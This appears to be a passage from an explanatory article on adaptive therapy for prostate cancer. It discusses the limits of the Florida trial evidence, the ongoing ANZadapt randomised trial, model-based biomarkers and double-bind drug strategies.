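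In *Response to Mistry*, the trial team showed that the adaptive and continuous groups at their hospital had similar tumour grades and starting PSA levels, but acknowledged that the comparison was not randomised. The hospital hadn't routinely measured one blood marker in the continuous group, so the team couldn't rule out a difference in that marker.

The 2022 results cover more patients over a longer period, but the men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment. The two groups' times to progression also aren't quite comparable. If a scan showed growth while a man in the adaptive group was off the drug, he could restart it and stay in the trial as long as the tumour responded. Only growth on the drug counted as progression, which could have lengthened the adaptive group's times. This rule wouldn't explain the difference in survival, but differences between the men in the two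 groups might.

Pausing treatment doesn't help in every trial. An earlier randomised trial compared intermittent with continuous hormone treatment in men whose cancer still responded to lower testosterone, and found neither superior. Zhang and colleagues point out that these men first had eight months of continuous treatment, which in simulations left hardly any sensitive cells to compete with resistant ones. This explanation fits their model, but they offered it after the results were known.

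### Trials since then

The randomised test that Mistry asked for is under way. The trial, described in ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, randomly assigns men to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. By August 2026 it had moved to follow-up. The registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, lists 168 participants and a primary completion date of November 2027. Until its results are available, the evidence that adaptive therapy prolongs life comes mainly from the small Florida trial.

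Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, list other trials in ovarian cancer, a soft-tissue cancer, melanoma and another common skin cancer. Many of these cancers have no marker as convenient as PSA, so doctors may have to rely on scans, which are usually months apart.

A second prostate trial in Florida treated 16 men whose cancer still responded to lower testosterone. *Adaptive therapy trials for metastatic prostate cancer* (Zhang, 2025) reports that fewer than half had progressed or died after a median follow-up of six years. Men whose PSA stayed high after the first course of treatment tended to progress early under the standard 50% rule. In January 2025, the team therefore began another trial that sets each man's threshold from a model of his first cycle. It had enrolled 11 of a planned 25 men by October.

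### When the model is wrong

The 2022 analysis predicted that every man in the continuous group would have done better on adaptive therapy. This is weak evidence, because the prediction comes from a model fitted to the same men's records. The model also used the same competition ratio for every patient and fitted three of them poorly.

Patients seem to differ in ways that matter for treatment. Gallagher and Maini identified some whose tumours behaved so differently that the threshold for pausing the drug would need to change during treatment. In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer* (2026), Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues used a man's PSA record from the first cycle to calculate how well he should do on adaptive therapy. Among 13 men with the more advanced form of the disease, higher scores went with longer times to progression (rank correlation 0.76).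 The score was also informative in 40 men with the less advanced form. The researchers calculated all the scores from old records, so nobody yet knows whether choosing treatments by score would help.

Doctors can also test a tumour's response before committing to a plan. Staňková and colleagues suggest giving short courses of two drugs in turn and using the fall in PSA after each course to estimate how many cells that drug affects. Repeated cycles give a doctor some of the practice that a trained shaper gets from restarting its rival, although a tumour never returns exactly to its earlier state.

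An error is also much more serious in a patient than in a simulation. Soboleva and colleagues warn that deliberately leaving a tumour large gives it more chances to mutate, spread and cause severe symptoms. If the sensitive cells are weak competitors, the patient takes these risks for little benefit.

Adaptive therapy mostly changes the balance between types of cell that already exist. A more ambitious approach, called a double bind, uses one drug to push the tumour towards a form of resistance that makes it vulnerable to a second drug. Staňková and colleagues cite a study in which small-cell lung cancers that had become resistant to an immune therapy responded much better to chemotherapy afterwards. This is closer to what the long-horizon antibodies did in simulation, but it requires more detailed knowledge of the rival. Stein and colleagues note that a cancer may have several ways to resist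 the same drug, and that different patients' tumours may evolve different ones. If a tumour becomes resistant in an unexpected way, it may not be vulnerable to the second drug.
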